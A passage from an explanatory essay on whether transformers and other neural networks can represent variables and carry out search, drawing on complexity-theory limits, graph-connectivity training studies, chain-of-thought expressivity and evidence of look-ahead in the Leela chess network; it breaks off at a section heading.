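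These are minimums, and in practice vectors need more numbers. Weller and colleagues adjusted document and query vectors directly, without using any text, to try to make them give the right results for every possible pair of documents. With 12 numbers per vector, this worked for 46 documents and failed at 47. For 100 documents it took more than 18 numbers, while the theorem's minimum is 4.

They then built a test called LIMIT out of very simple sentences. It has 50,000 documents, each listing what an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes quokkas?", each with two documents as right answers. All the right answers come from the same 46 documents, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair of them. A smaller version contains only those 46 documents.

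| System | What it stores per document | Right documents in the top 100 of 50,000 | Right documents in the top 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | One vector of 4,096 numbers | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemini Embed | One vector of 3,072 numbers | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embed | One vector of 4,096 numbers | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | Several vectors | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 | Weighted word counts | 93.6% | 97.8% |

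BM25, a keyword-matching formula from the 1990s, beats every neural system on the list. Training an embedding model on similar examples raised the share of right documents it ranked in the top ten from near zero to only 2.8 per cent, so unfamiliar material doesn't explain the difference. But a system that relies on exact symbols won't find "spectacles" for someone who asked about glasses. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items with synonyms, BM25's score on the small version fell by more than 89 per cent, and it did worse than most of the single-vector models.

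The theorem can't account for the LIMIT scores. Applied to the 1,000 pairs that models must retrieve in LIMIT, the volume argument only rules out vectors with fewer than three numbers. Vectors of 12 numbers are enough for the small version if one sets the numbers directly, yet models with 4,096 fail at it. So most of the failure must come from how the models learn to make their vectors. Weller and colleagues also suspect weaknesses other than dimension.

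### A vector for every token

Weller and colleagues gave the same 46 documents and all 1,000 queries to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, in a single prompt. It answered every query correctly. Gemini also uses dense vectors, so density alone can't explain the search engines' failures.

The engine has to compress each document before it receives a query. A language model keeps a separate vector for each token, so its memory grows with the text. A thousand tokens at 512 numbers each come to 512,000 numbers in every layer. The model also makes more than one comparison, because each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, and later layers can form new queries from the results of earlier ones. It can also find a set of documents one at a time instead of with a single query, by writing down one name and running again to look for the next.

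Something like the theorem still applies inside the model. An attention head often compares vectors of only 64 numbers. If these vectors had length 1, the head could not pick out every possible set of 100 tokens from 1,000 with the margin above, because that takes at least 135 numbers. The last step of a language model also compares a single vector with the whole vocabulary, but only one token has to score highest, so the theorem requires just five numbers for a vocabulary of 37,000. Weller and colleagues say that their result may not hold for other architectures.

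Binding is also much easier when each token has its own vector. The sum (1, 1, 1, 1) was ambiguous because it combined everything in one vector. If "red", "square", "blue" and "circle" keep their own vectors, adding one tag to the first two and a different tag to the other two is enough to mark the pairs, so no grid is needed.

### How trained models keep things together

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that language models learn to do this. They gave a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city each person lived in. They hypothesized that the model adds one tag, which they called a binding ID, to the vectors for Alice and France, and another to those for Bob and Thailand. To answer a question about Bob, the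 model would look for the country with Bob's tag.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many sentences. They then added it to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, without changing the words. If the tags bind people to countries, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Accuracy on the original answers fell from 99 and 100 per cent to 0 and 3 per cent. Swapping the people's tags had nearly the same effect. Swapping both people's and countries' tags, which should restore the original pairs, brought accuracy back to 97 and 99 per cent, and using random vectors in place of the tags changed almost nothing. It is hard to see how vectors without internal structure could produce these results. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families,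 although on one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism.

The tags seem to be related to order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports that part of the model's activations mainly encodes whether an item came first, second or third, and that altering this part changes which attribute the model assigns to which entity.

Order becomes less reliable as lists grow beyond two people. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models on lists of up to 20 groups. In a short version of the test, the model processes "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and is asked what Tim loves. Before it answers, the experimenters replace the vector at its last token with one from another run, in which Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was about her. If that vector encodes a position, the output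 should be "jam", because jam is second in the original list. If it encodes the name Ann, the output should be "ale". If it points directly to the answer from the other run, the output should be "pie".

The models use all three signals. Position dominates at the start and end of a list, but in the middle of a list of 20 it accounts for only about 20 per cent of the behaviour, and many of the remaining answers are neighbouring entries. The models compensate by relying more on the other two signals, and a formula that combines all three predicts their output probabilities with 95 per cent agreement. The weakness of position in the middle of a list is probably the best evidence for a mild version of the soup premise. A model that kept 20 search branches in its text would have the most trouble telling apart the ones in the middle.

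### Variables that nobody programmed

Symbols do more than keep pairs together. Marcus's complaint was about variables, which a rule can use whatever their values are. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables in Llama3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The model received two examples of a pattern made from random words, either ABA ("dog pen dog") or ABB ("dog pen pen"), and had to complete a third with new words. It was right 95 per cent of the time, and because the words were random, associations between them could not have helped.

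Yang and colleagues traced the computation to three groups of attention heads. Heads in early layers compare the words within each example and mark each word as an A or a B. Heads in the middle layers predict which of the two should come next. Late heads then find the word that currently fills that role and output it. This last step corresponds to dereferencing in programming, which means using a variable to fetch its value.

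The key test again replaced activations. "Dog pen dog" and "pen dog dog" both end in "dog", but the last word plays the role of A in the first and B in the second. Moving the heads' output from one run to the other pushed the model towards the other rule's answer, which would not have happened if the heads carried only the word. Yang and colleagues also disabled the heads one after another, starting with those that had the largest effect, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the least relevant heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of them before the probability fell as far.

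The variables in the outputs of the first two groups still contain some trace of the particular word, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the model only approximates a symbolic procedure. The task also has only two rules and a single step. The result shows that a network can learn to use variables, contrary to the claim that it never could, but it doesn't show how reliably models do so over a hundred steps.

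Architecture matters less than the training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the same two patterns. They then swapped the internal code for A with the code for B and counted how often the network switched to the other rule's answer. The network almost never switched when trained on 200 examples, but always did when trained on 100,000. A plain network without attention also reached 100 per cent, which counts against the view that symbol-like processing has to be built in.

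In their most useful experiment for the recall premise, Li and Webb trained some networks on data in which each word appeared only as an A or only as a B. These networks scored near the maximum on new problems of the same kind, but swapping the codes had almost no effect, so they had evidently learned which words go where. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, networks trained this way on a small vocabulary failed. A network could thus score well by learning either a rule or a table of associations, and which one it learned depended only on the diversity of the data. With a vocabulary of 100 words, swapping the codes worked 5 per cent of the time in networks trained on the two patterns and 95 per cent of the time in networks trained on ten longer ones.

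The networks in this study developed only the first of the three groups of heads and applied the rule in a different way, so they are an imperfect guide to large models. Still, large models train on far more varied text than these networks did.

### Fractured representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, they propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". The network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces (fractured), and things that should be independent affect each other (entangled). Kumar and colleagues compare the result to spaghetti code, in which copies of the same logic turn up in many files.

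Kumar and colleagues' main example is a picture of a skull. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred it over many generations by choosing which images should have offspring. Each image came from a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour. They trained a second network in the ordinary way to draw the same skull, and it succeeded almost perfectly, but its internal structure was very different. The bred network represented the skull's symmetry early on and used it throughout, and changing one particular weight opened and closed the mouth. The trained network built the left and right sides separately out of irregular patches, and changing any weight just distorted the picture.

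For language models the evidence is more indirect. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. Addition shouldn't depend on what is being added, so the model may have had more than one way of doing it. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues rightly point out that better coverage could have hidden the fracture without removing it, but this also means that good behaviour can't count against their hypothesis. Studies of the internals are more convincing. For instance, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello kept track of the board with a large collection of local rules, some of which applied only to particular squares.

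Fracture differs from the fault the soup premise describes, because a fractured network may keep every part of a problem separate and still apply a rule correctly to some parts and wrongly to others. When generating successors in a search, such a solver might identify the legal moves correctly in familiar positions and get them wrong in unfamiliar ones, without any sign that it had switched to a different set of rules.

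It is unclear how common this is in large models. The skull network learned from a single image, and Li and Webb's results suggest that training data with so little diversity would lead to shortcuts. Kumar and colleagues say that a network trained on trillions of skulls might discover symmetry, but they caution that more data might just produce more fragments.

Two later studies by overlapping groups suggest that fracture matters and that training can reduce it. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) took networks that drew the same curve or picture and retrained them repeatedly on one part of it. Those with a unified representation kept the rest much better. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a network alongside a second one that compressed its activations, and rewarded the first for being compressible,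 which favours regular patterns. A small transformer trained this way on division modulo 97 reached 99 per cent accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps. An ordinary transformer fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps, and regular patterns formed gradually until, after about 79,000 steps, it could solve nearly all the unseen problems. So ordinary training can produce a general procedure, at least on a small problem, if it goes on for long enough.

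### Can similarity supply identity?

Saba bases his claim that networks can judge similarity but not sameness on an argument in *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy* (Communications of the ACM). He argues that networks define concepts by their similarity to other concepts, and that "similarity without identity leads to an infinite regress" because those other concepts are themselves defined only by similarity.

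The regress is about how concepts get their meaning, and search can do without meaning. Brooks's program reasons about cats just as well when "cat" becomes g0537. A search needs a reliable way to check whether two items are the same, and similarity can provide that if the items come from a fixed list. Suppose every token's vector has length 1, and no two different tokens have a dot product above 0.9. If we subtract 0.9 from the dot product, replace negative results with zero, and multiply by 10, we get 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 if they are different. A network's layers can perform all of these operations. Digital computers depend on a similar trick, since the voltages in a chip vary continuously and the circuits treat everything near one level as a 1.

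Two different objects can also share a description, like two red blocks on a table. The token vectors don't distinguish them, but the model can use position and binding IDs to give each block its own tag. The ABA task tests sameness directly, because the model has to detect that the third word repeats the first, whatever that word is.

One of Saba's own examples shows a harder identity problem. Given a sentence about Barcelona celebrating a win over Real Madrid while preparing to vote on independence, ChatGPT used a single symbol for the city and the football club. No threshold can separate the two, because the text uses one word for both. A symbolic program couldn't separate them either unless a person had already distinguished the city from the club.

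The remaining objection is about error rates. An equality check in ordinary code is exact by design, but a network has to learn its own and may learn it imperfectly, as the traces of particular words in Llama's variables suggest. Methodical search needs a very reliable check because it uses the check so often. A program that compares each new state with every earlier one makes about 500,000 comparisons to process 1,000 states. At an error rate of one per million comparisons, the chance of at least one mistake is about 39 per cent, and a single wrong match can make the program discard the only branch that leads to the goal.

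## How much search fits into one pass through a network?

Even a network that compares states without error must fit its comparisons into a fixed number of layers. The critics' argument from fixed work holds for search only if many of the search steps must be done one after another.

### Serial depth

Serial depth is the number of steps that must happen in order because each needs the result of the one before. A transformer layer updates the vectors of all tokens at the same time, using the previous layer's output. A ten-page puzzle therefore gets far more total computation than a ten-word question, because each layer has more vectors to update, but both get the same number of serial steps.

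A computation's serial depth, the number of steps that happen one after another, can be much smaller than its total work. One person adding up 1,024 numbers does 1,023 additions in a row. If 512 people each add one pair, 256 of them then add those results in pairs, and so on, they finish in ten rounds, still with 1,023 additions in total. So a critic who claims that a problem needs many serial steps has to show that no parallel method can solve it in a few, not just that the usual method takes many.

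Designers had good reason to accept shallow networks, because hardware can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which makes training on huge amounts of text affordable. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) speculate in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theorists study serial depth with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. The gates include AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a general method needs a family of circuits, one for every length *n*.

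TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that such a family can solve with these four kinds of gates, if the size grows no faster than a polynomial in *n* (such as *n*³) and the depth stays constant however long the input gets. A gate may take any number of inputs.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering in a single pass, can only solve problems in TC⁰. They assume that the number of bits used to store each number grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*, the number of tokens. That is enough bits for one token to hold a pointer to any other. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sketches how such proofs work. A small circuit of constant depth can replace each part of a layer. Attention is the hardest part to replace because it averages over *n* tokens, which the circuit does using majority gates. Stacking a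 constant number of these circuits gives another circuit of constant depth.

To show that a problem is beyond a single pass, one then has to show that it lies outside TC⁰. Larger classes contain TC⁰ as follows:

TC⁰ ⊆ NC¹ ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P ⊆ NP.

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains the problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. L contains the problems that need only a logarithmic amount of working memory, and NL contains the problems that need only that much if the computer may also make lucky guesses. Unlike TC⁰ circuits, NC¹ circuits have no majority gates, their gates take at most two inputs, and their depth may grow with the logarithm of *n*.

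Deciding whether a directed graph has a path from one vertex to another is among the hardest problems in NL. If it were in TC⁰, everything else in NL would be too. Most researchers doubt this, but nobody has ruled it out. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, whether TC⁰ equals P, which contains NL, was still an open question in August 2026. Each limit in the table therefore rests on an assumption.

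| What a fixed number of layers cannot do in one pass | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|
| Simulate every finite-state machine | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Decide whether any directed graph has a path between two vertices | TC⁰ ≠ NL |
| Solve any system of linear equations | TC⁰ ≠ P |
| Decide whether any logical formula can be made true | TC⁰ ≠ NP |

None of these limits depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a much stronger conjecture about logical formulas that OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof.

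Merrill and Sabharwal point out that these limits apply only to exact solutions and "large enough" inputs. A model that handled every graph with up to a thousand vertices but failed on larger ones would be consistent with the limits.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit that doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. Their task is a chain of look-ups, in which the entry found in one table determines where to look in the next. The prompt lists the last table first and puts the question at the end. A language model processes each token without using later text, so it computes the vectors for the last table without any information about which entry will matter. They showed that a model with *L* layers can't do *L* look-ups in one pass unless its size grows as a power of *n*. A model with *L* + 1 layers can be very small and still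 do them, and so can a one-layer model that writes down each result.

The theorem proves that depth matters in principle, but it hardly constrains real models. It only rules out networks in which the product of the number of heads, the length of their vectors and the bits per number is at most *n* to the power 2^(−4*L*). For two layers and a million tokens, that limit is about 1.06, which every network exceeds.

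### Path merging

Like addition, finding a path has a parallel method, called path merging, even though it seems to require many steps in sequence. Every vertex keeps a list of the vertices it can reach. In each round, every vertex takes the lists of the vertices already on its list and adds them to its own. The table shows this for the earlier graph, with edges S→A, S→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and D→G. It omits E and G, which have no outgoing edges.

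| Vertex | At the start (one edge) | After round 1 (up to two edges) | After round 2 (up to four edges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | A, B | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D, E, G |
| A | C | C, E | C, E |
| B | D | D, G | D, G |
| C | E | E | E |
| D | G | G | G |

G is three edges from S, so adding it to S's list takes two rounds. By the second round, S's list includes B and B's list includes G. Each round doubles the distance covered, so ten rounds are enough for a path of 1,000 edges and twenty for a path of a million.

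Let Bᵣ(*i*, *j*) mean that there is a path of at most 2ʳ edges from *i* to *j*. B₀(*i*, *j*) holds if *i* has an edge to *j* or *i* = *j*. Bᵣ₊₁(*i*, *j*) holds if Bᵣ(*i*, *k*) and Bᵣ(*k*, *j*) both hold for some vertex *k*.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, turned this into a transformer. It has 17 layers to set up the problem, two for each doubling and one to produce the answer. So depth that grows with the logarithm of the number of vertices is enough for graph connectivity, which a fixed depth can't handle if TC⁰ ≠ NL. Widening a fixed-depth network doesn't help as long as the width is polynomial, because the network stays within TC⁰. Even logarithmic depth isn't enough for every system of linear equations unless every problem in P can be parallelised in this way, which is also an open question.

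Attention makes the doubling possible because S's vector can draw directly on D's even though no edge joins them. Graph neural networks pass information only along the edges of the graph. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) shows that these networks need polynomial depth where a transformer needs only logarithmic depth.

Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for any graph with up to 128 vertices, and 80 layers for up to 2.1 billion, which they call practically unbounded. But their construction also uses a blank token for every triple of vertices, to record whether a path from the first to the third goes through the second. That takes about 2.1 million blank tokens for 128 vertices and around 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion. On big graphs, memory would limit this method long before the number of layers did.

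Path merging only partly meets the criteria for search. It meets the first two, since A and B have separate lists and only real edges can extend them. It evaluates the result just once, when it checks whether G is on the list. The lists record what the network has covered, but there is no frontier of untried branches, and reaching a dead end such as E doesn't make it backtrack. It clearly fails the last criterion, because if the goal were E instead of G, every round would do the same work and only the final check would differ.

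So path merging searches the whole graph in parallel rather than one branch at a time. It is exhaustive within its radius, so it can't overlook a branch there the way a wandering solver can. The drawback is that it works out everything that every vertex can reach, even when the problem doesn't require it.

It also needs a vector for every state, which is easy when the prompt lists the whole graph. A prompt for the 8-puzzle lists only nine squares, but 181,440 arrangements are reachable from any start. A network would have to generate these states before it could merge any paths between them. The results on graph connectivity are therefore weak evidence about puzzles and games, where the prompt gives only the rules that define the graph.

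### What training finds

A construction like Merrill and Sabharwal's proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on its examples, and it can end up with quite different weights that do just as well on those examples. A proof that no suitable weights exist, however, also rules out learning them.

In some cases experiment and theory agree. Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks to follow a sequence of shuffles of five objects and report the arrangement after each one. Doubling the length of the sequence a network could follow took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four that their theory requires. In six-layer networks, doubling the width added only about seven shuffles.

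In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on graphs whose edges run both ways. With *L* layers and no negative weights, it can determine which vertices are connected in every graph where connected vertices are at most 3^*L* edges apart, but it must fail on some graphs where the greatest distance is one edge longer. Each layer can triple the distance covered instead of doubling it because attention can match two vertices whose lists of reachable vertices overlap, then copy the second vertex's list to the first. If each list reaches *d* edges, the matched vertices can be 2*d* edges apart, and copying the list adds another *d*.

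Two layers should therefore be enough to detect connections between vertices up to nine steps apart. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices, and the networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But they got nearly every graph wrong when it consisted of two separate chains of ten vertices, even though connected vertices in these graphs are at most nine steps apart. The networks had learned to predict that two vertices are connected if both have many edges.

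The cause was that some of the training graphs had connections too long for the network to trace. On those graphs, the guess about busy vertices reduced the error when the real algorithm couldn't. The same kind of network learned the algorithm when Ye and colleagues removed those graphs, so examples that are too hard for a network can cause it to learn a worse method.

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov, Pawar and colleagues trained small transformers to name the next vertex on a path from a start to a goal in a graph without loops. In ordinary random graphs, the goal was usually one or two steps away, and networks trained on them did badly when it was five steps away. Saparov and colleagues then balanced the training data so that all distances up to 20 were equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. A six-layer network trained on this data was close to perfect,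 including on ordinary random graphs.

They also checked how the network did this, first changing individual attention weights to see which ones affected the answer, then altering parts of the input to see what information each of those weights relied on. In most cases the network was merging paths, and they found no path merging when they analyzed an untrained network the same way. The trained network didn't always merge the longest lists available, probably because it had more layers than it needed. A network trained only on distances up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

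With eight layers, the share of successful training runs fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues then kept the graphs at 31 vertices and made the networks bigger, and found no clear relation between a network's size and the amount of training it needed. They concluded that standard training would not teach future transformers to search. That was a bold forecast, since some of the experiments used networks with vectors of only 16 numbers, though they did allow that much larger models might behave differently. The experiments do show that path merging can be hard to learn even when a network has enough layers for it.

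A network can also learn a graph during training instead of reading it in the prompt. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) gave networks only the names of two vertices and asked whether the first could reach the second. The networks did well on two-dimensional grids, where every edge leads one step right or one step up. They did worse on grids with more dimensions, and did poorly on graphs made of many separate chains. Bigger networks did better on grids but did not improve comparably on chains.

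On a grid, no search is necessary. If a network learns each vertex's coordinates, it can tell whether one vertex is reachable from another by checking that the second is not to the left of the first or below it. Point (4, 3) is reachable from (2, 3), but (3, 1) is not. The dense vector makes this very pure form of amortisation possible by turning a question about paths into a comparison of positions.

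Two coordinates are also enough to map chains. For the chains A→B→C and D→E→F, if A, B and C are at (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), and D, E and F are at (4, 1), (5, 2) and (6, 3), the same test gives the right answer for every pair. Roy and Saparov think that chains are hard because they don't fit into such a map as easily. But since a suitable map exists, the difficulty is probably that training doesn't find it.

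### The depth ceiling

Saparov and colleagues mixed easy and hard problems, so their networks could learn to look one step ahead and build on that. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis removed this help in *The Depth Ceiling* (April 2026). They used star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. The model was given the end of one branch as its target and had to name the first vertex on the way there. The branches look alike near the centre, so the model could beat a guess only by tracing the whole branch. Each model was trained on a single branch length and received no credit for partial progress.

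| Model | How it learned the task | Most look-ahead steps |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers | Training from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Further training | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Further training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, written reasoning switched off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

These figures are generous, because Xu and colleagues counted a depth as solved if a model did detectably better than chance for at least one branch count. Going from 1.6 million parameters to GPT-4o added only two steps. Greater size mainly helped with graphs with more branches.

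Other results in the study don't fit the explanation that this is a limit on serial depth. Models trained on six, seven or eight steps stayed at chance, while models trained on shorter branches handled up to eight steps without further training. So models could carry out a procedure at depths where they could not discover it through training. When Xu and colleagues trained a model to write out the steps, it solved graphs with twenty steps after only 20 training updates. They also taught the small transformer to write out the steps and then gradually removed the text, after which it could handle six steps in one pass on graphs with two branches.

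So the difficulty lies largely in discovering the procedure. If a network gets no credit until the whole procedure works, nothing guides it towards the early parts. But real training data contains problems of every length, so the limit may be higher for skills that models learn from ordinary text. Xu and colleagues also could not train GPT-5.4 further, so its seven steps are a lower bound.

Star graphs also test less of a model's search ability than they seem to. In the small transformer, attention concentrated on the route from the target back to the centre. Every vertex has only one predecessor, so a model working backwards never has to choose between alternatives. The search tree doesn't branch, as with Newell and Simon's equation. The task therefore measures how many dependent steps a model can take in one pass.

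### One pass for each move

A model that writes before it answers gets another pass through the network with every token. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much these extra passes add to what a somewhat idealised transformer can compute, given a prompt of *n* tokens.

| Written steps | What they add |
|---|---|
| About log *n* | Nothing beyond TC⁰, by a later proof |
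| About *n* | Simulating any finite-state machine |
| About *n*² | Deciding whether a directed graph has a path between two vertices |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Every problem in P, and no others |

The second and third rows are gains over a single pass only if TC⁰ differs from NC¹ and NL. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can if it writes *T* steps.

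In the proofs, the text serves as a Turing machine's tape, the extendable memory that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks lacked. Each written token records the symbol the machine wrote in one step and the direction it moved. To read the tape at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the moves so far, finds the last time the machine was at that position, and retrieves the symbol it wrote then. The text is never erased, and the model needs no other memory. However, Merrill and Sabharwal say that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical.

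Ma and Sojoudi's *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (November 2026) applies this approach to depth-first search, with computer-checked proofs. The model writes one vertex per pass, and its text is the record of where it has been. Ma and Sojoudi asked how many layers the model needs to choose the next vertex correctly.

One layer is enough only if it is very large. On dense graphs with *N* vertices, its size (heads times vector length times bits per number) must grow at least in proportion to *N*². With two layers, a size proportional to *N* log *N* is enough, because the first layer can bind each edge's source to its target. The prompt writes each edge as two tokens, source first, then target, and a single layer has to find the right target when nothing in the target's vector identifies its source. In a two-layer network, the first layer copies each source into the vector of the target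 that follows it, and the second can then look up edges by source. Neither bound depends on an unproved assumption.

The second layer has two competing attention heads. One gives a high score to every vertex that the current vertex has an edge to, but cancels the score if that vertex is already in the text. The other gives a lower score to the vertex from which the search first reached the current one. The model therefore moves to a new vertex whenever it can and otherwise backtracks.

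On the example graph, the model starts at S and writes A, C and E. E has no outgoing edges, so the model falls back on the lower score and writes C. C's only edge leads to E, which is already in the text, so the model writes A and then S. S also has an edge to B, which is not yet in the text, so B has the highest score. The model writes B, D and G, then stops. The full trace is S, A, C, E, C, A, S, B, D, G.

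This meets all five criteria for methodical search, including the record and the choice that depends on the result. But the search takes more than one pass, because each pass works out only a single move and the rest of the search is recorded in the text.

Additional layers let the model look ahead before it moves. They merge paths, so the distance it can check roughly doubles with each layer. A model with *k* ≥ 3 layers can check whether a move leads to the goal within 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps, which is two steps with three layers, three with four and 129 with ten. On the example graph, a four-layer model can detect from S that B leads to G, so it moves to B and never visits A. Ma and Sojoudi caution that this check alone doesn't guarantee the shortest path, or a shorter search in the worst case.

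They also proved that training can find the two-layer method. They trained on a single small graph, with its vertices relabelled in every possible way, and showed that the error then falls towards zero on all graphs with the same number of vertices. In an experiment with 16 vertices, the trained network eventually chose a correct move in all 64,325 test positions, taken from 300 random graphs.

That is a much better result than Saparov and colleagues had in 2024, when they trained small networks to continue depth-first traces. Three layers were enough to learn the task, but the networks had more trouble as the graphs grew, and making them bigger didn't make up for the extra computation. But Ma and Sojoudi made things considerably easier by setting the first layer and part of the second by hand, and training only the weights that decide what the two heads attend to. The theorem therefore doesn't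 cover a network that has to learn to use the text as a record of its search.

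## Do networks trained on games look ahead inside?

The network that Ma and Sojoudi trained listed every vertex it visited, so anyone could follow its search. A network that plays a board game usually outputs only a move. It may have computed what follows from that move or recognised a familiar kind of position, and the move alone doesn't show which. To find out, researchers have to examine the network's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer.

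### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers can use a probe, which is a small model, to test whether a chess network represents the move it will make on its next turn. They run the network on thousands of positions, save its activations, and train the probe to predict that move from them. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the activations contain the information in some form.

Finding this information with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. The probe may be computing it instead. A probe as powerful as a chess engine could find the best move from any activations that record where the pieces are, even if the network had never computed a move. Researchers therefore keep their probes very simple, and train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights for comparison. Even a simple probe may detect something that has no effect on the output, such as a by-product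 of another computation.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in an activation. If copying in an activation from a run on a slightly different input changes the output, the network was using information carried there. Ablation is a cruder test that sets the activation to zero. Both tests need controls, since damage almost anywhere can make a network worse, and both can miss information that the network stores in several places at once.

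### A future move inside a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) applies all these methods to Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela normally combines a neural network with a program that searches a tree of moves. Jenner and colleagues removed the search program and studied only the policy network, which still plays strong chess. It takes a position and gives a probability for every legal move in one forward pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps one vector for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move using the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called the target square.

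Leela is an obvious candidate for amortisation. This version learned by imitating the results of tree searches guided by an earlier network, so it might have learned to give the answer without doing anything like the search.

Many chess positions don't require look-ahead, so the researchers selected positions that probably do. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves. ("Move" here means one player's turn, so the third move is the first player's second turn.) They kept only the puzzles that the full Leela network could solve and a smaller, weaker version could not, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

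For each puzzle, the researchers made a second board that differed in one small detail, such as an extra or missing piece. They chose details that changed the strong network's preferred move but hardly affected the weak one's, because a shallow rule of thumb would probably miss them. Then they copied vectors from the run on the second board into the run on the first, one square and one layer at a time.

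They measured the damage in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the network gives the right move. The log odds are 0 when *p* is 50 per cent. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's target and the square that differed between the boards, lowered them by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent. So in the example, the network's preference for the knight move depends heavily on its vector for h4, a square that no piece will reach until two moves later.

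The information also has to get from h4 to g6, where the network scores the knight move. Jenner and colleagues found an attention head in the twelfth layer that often carries it. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that brings information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. This did far more damage than setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together.

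Other heads link squares according to how a particular chess piece moves. Of the 360 heads, the researchers identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could compute which squares it would attack from there. To test this, the researchers took puzzles with longer solutions and blocked the information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that would be standing on it. In 60 per cent of these puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

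Finally, they trained a probe to identify the third move. The probe compares the vectors of two squares the way an attention head compares a query with a key. It found the third move's target square 92 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent for a probe on a random copy of the network.

The patching results are the stronger evidence, because they show that Leela's choice depends on information about a later move. But the filtering favoured look-ahead, and the 92 per cent applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear best line, so it doesn't measure how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game. Jenner and colleagues also point out that they studied a single line of play in each puzzle. Searching would also require comparing that line with others.

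Leela could also have learned each type of sacrifice as a single pattern that includes the square where it ends. Patching h4 would then disrupt the pattern, even if the network never computed what happens after the knight is captured. The results for the piece heads suggest that the network computes what a piece would do from its future square, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

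### Longer lines and rival lines

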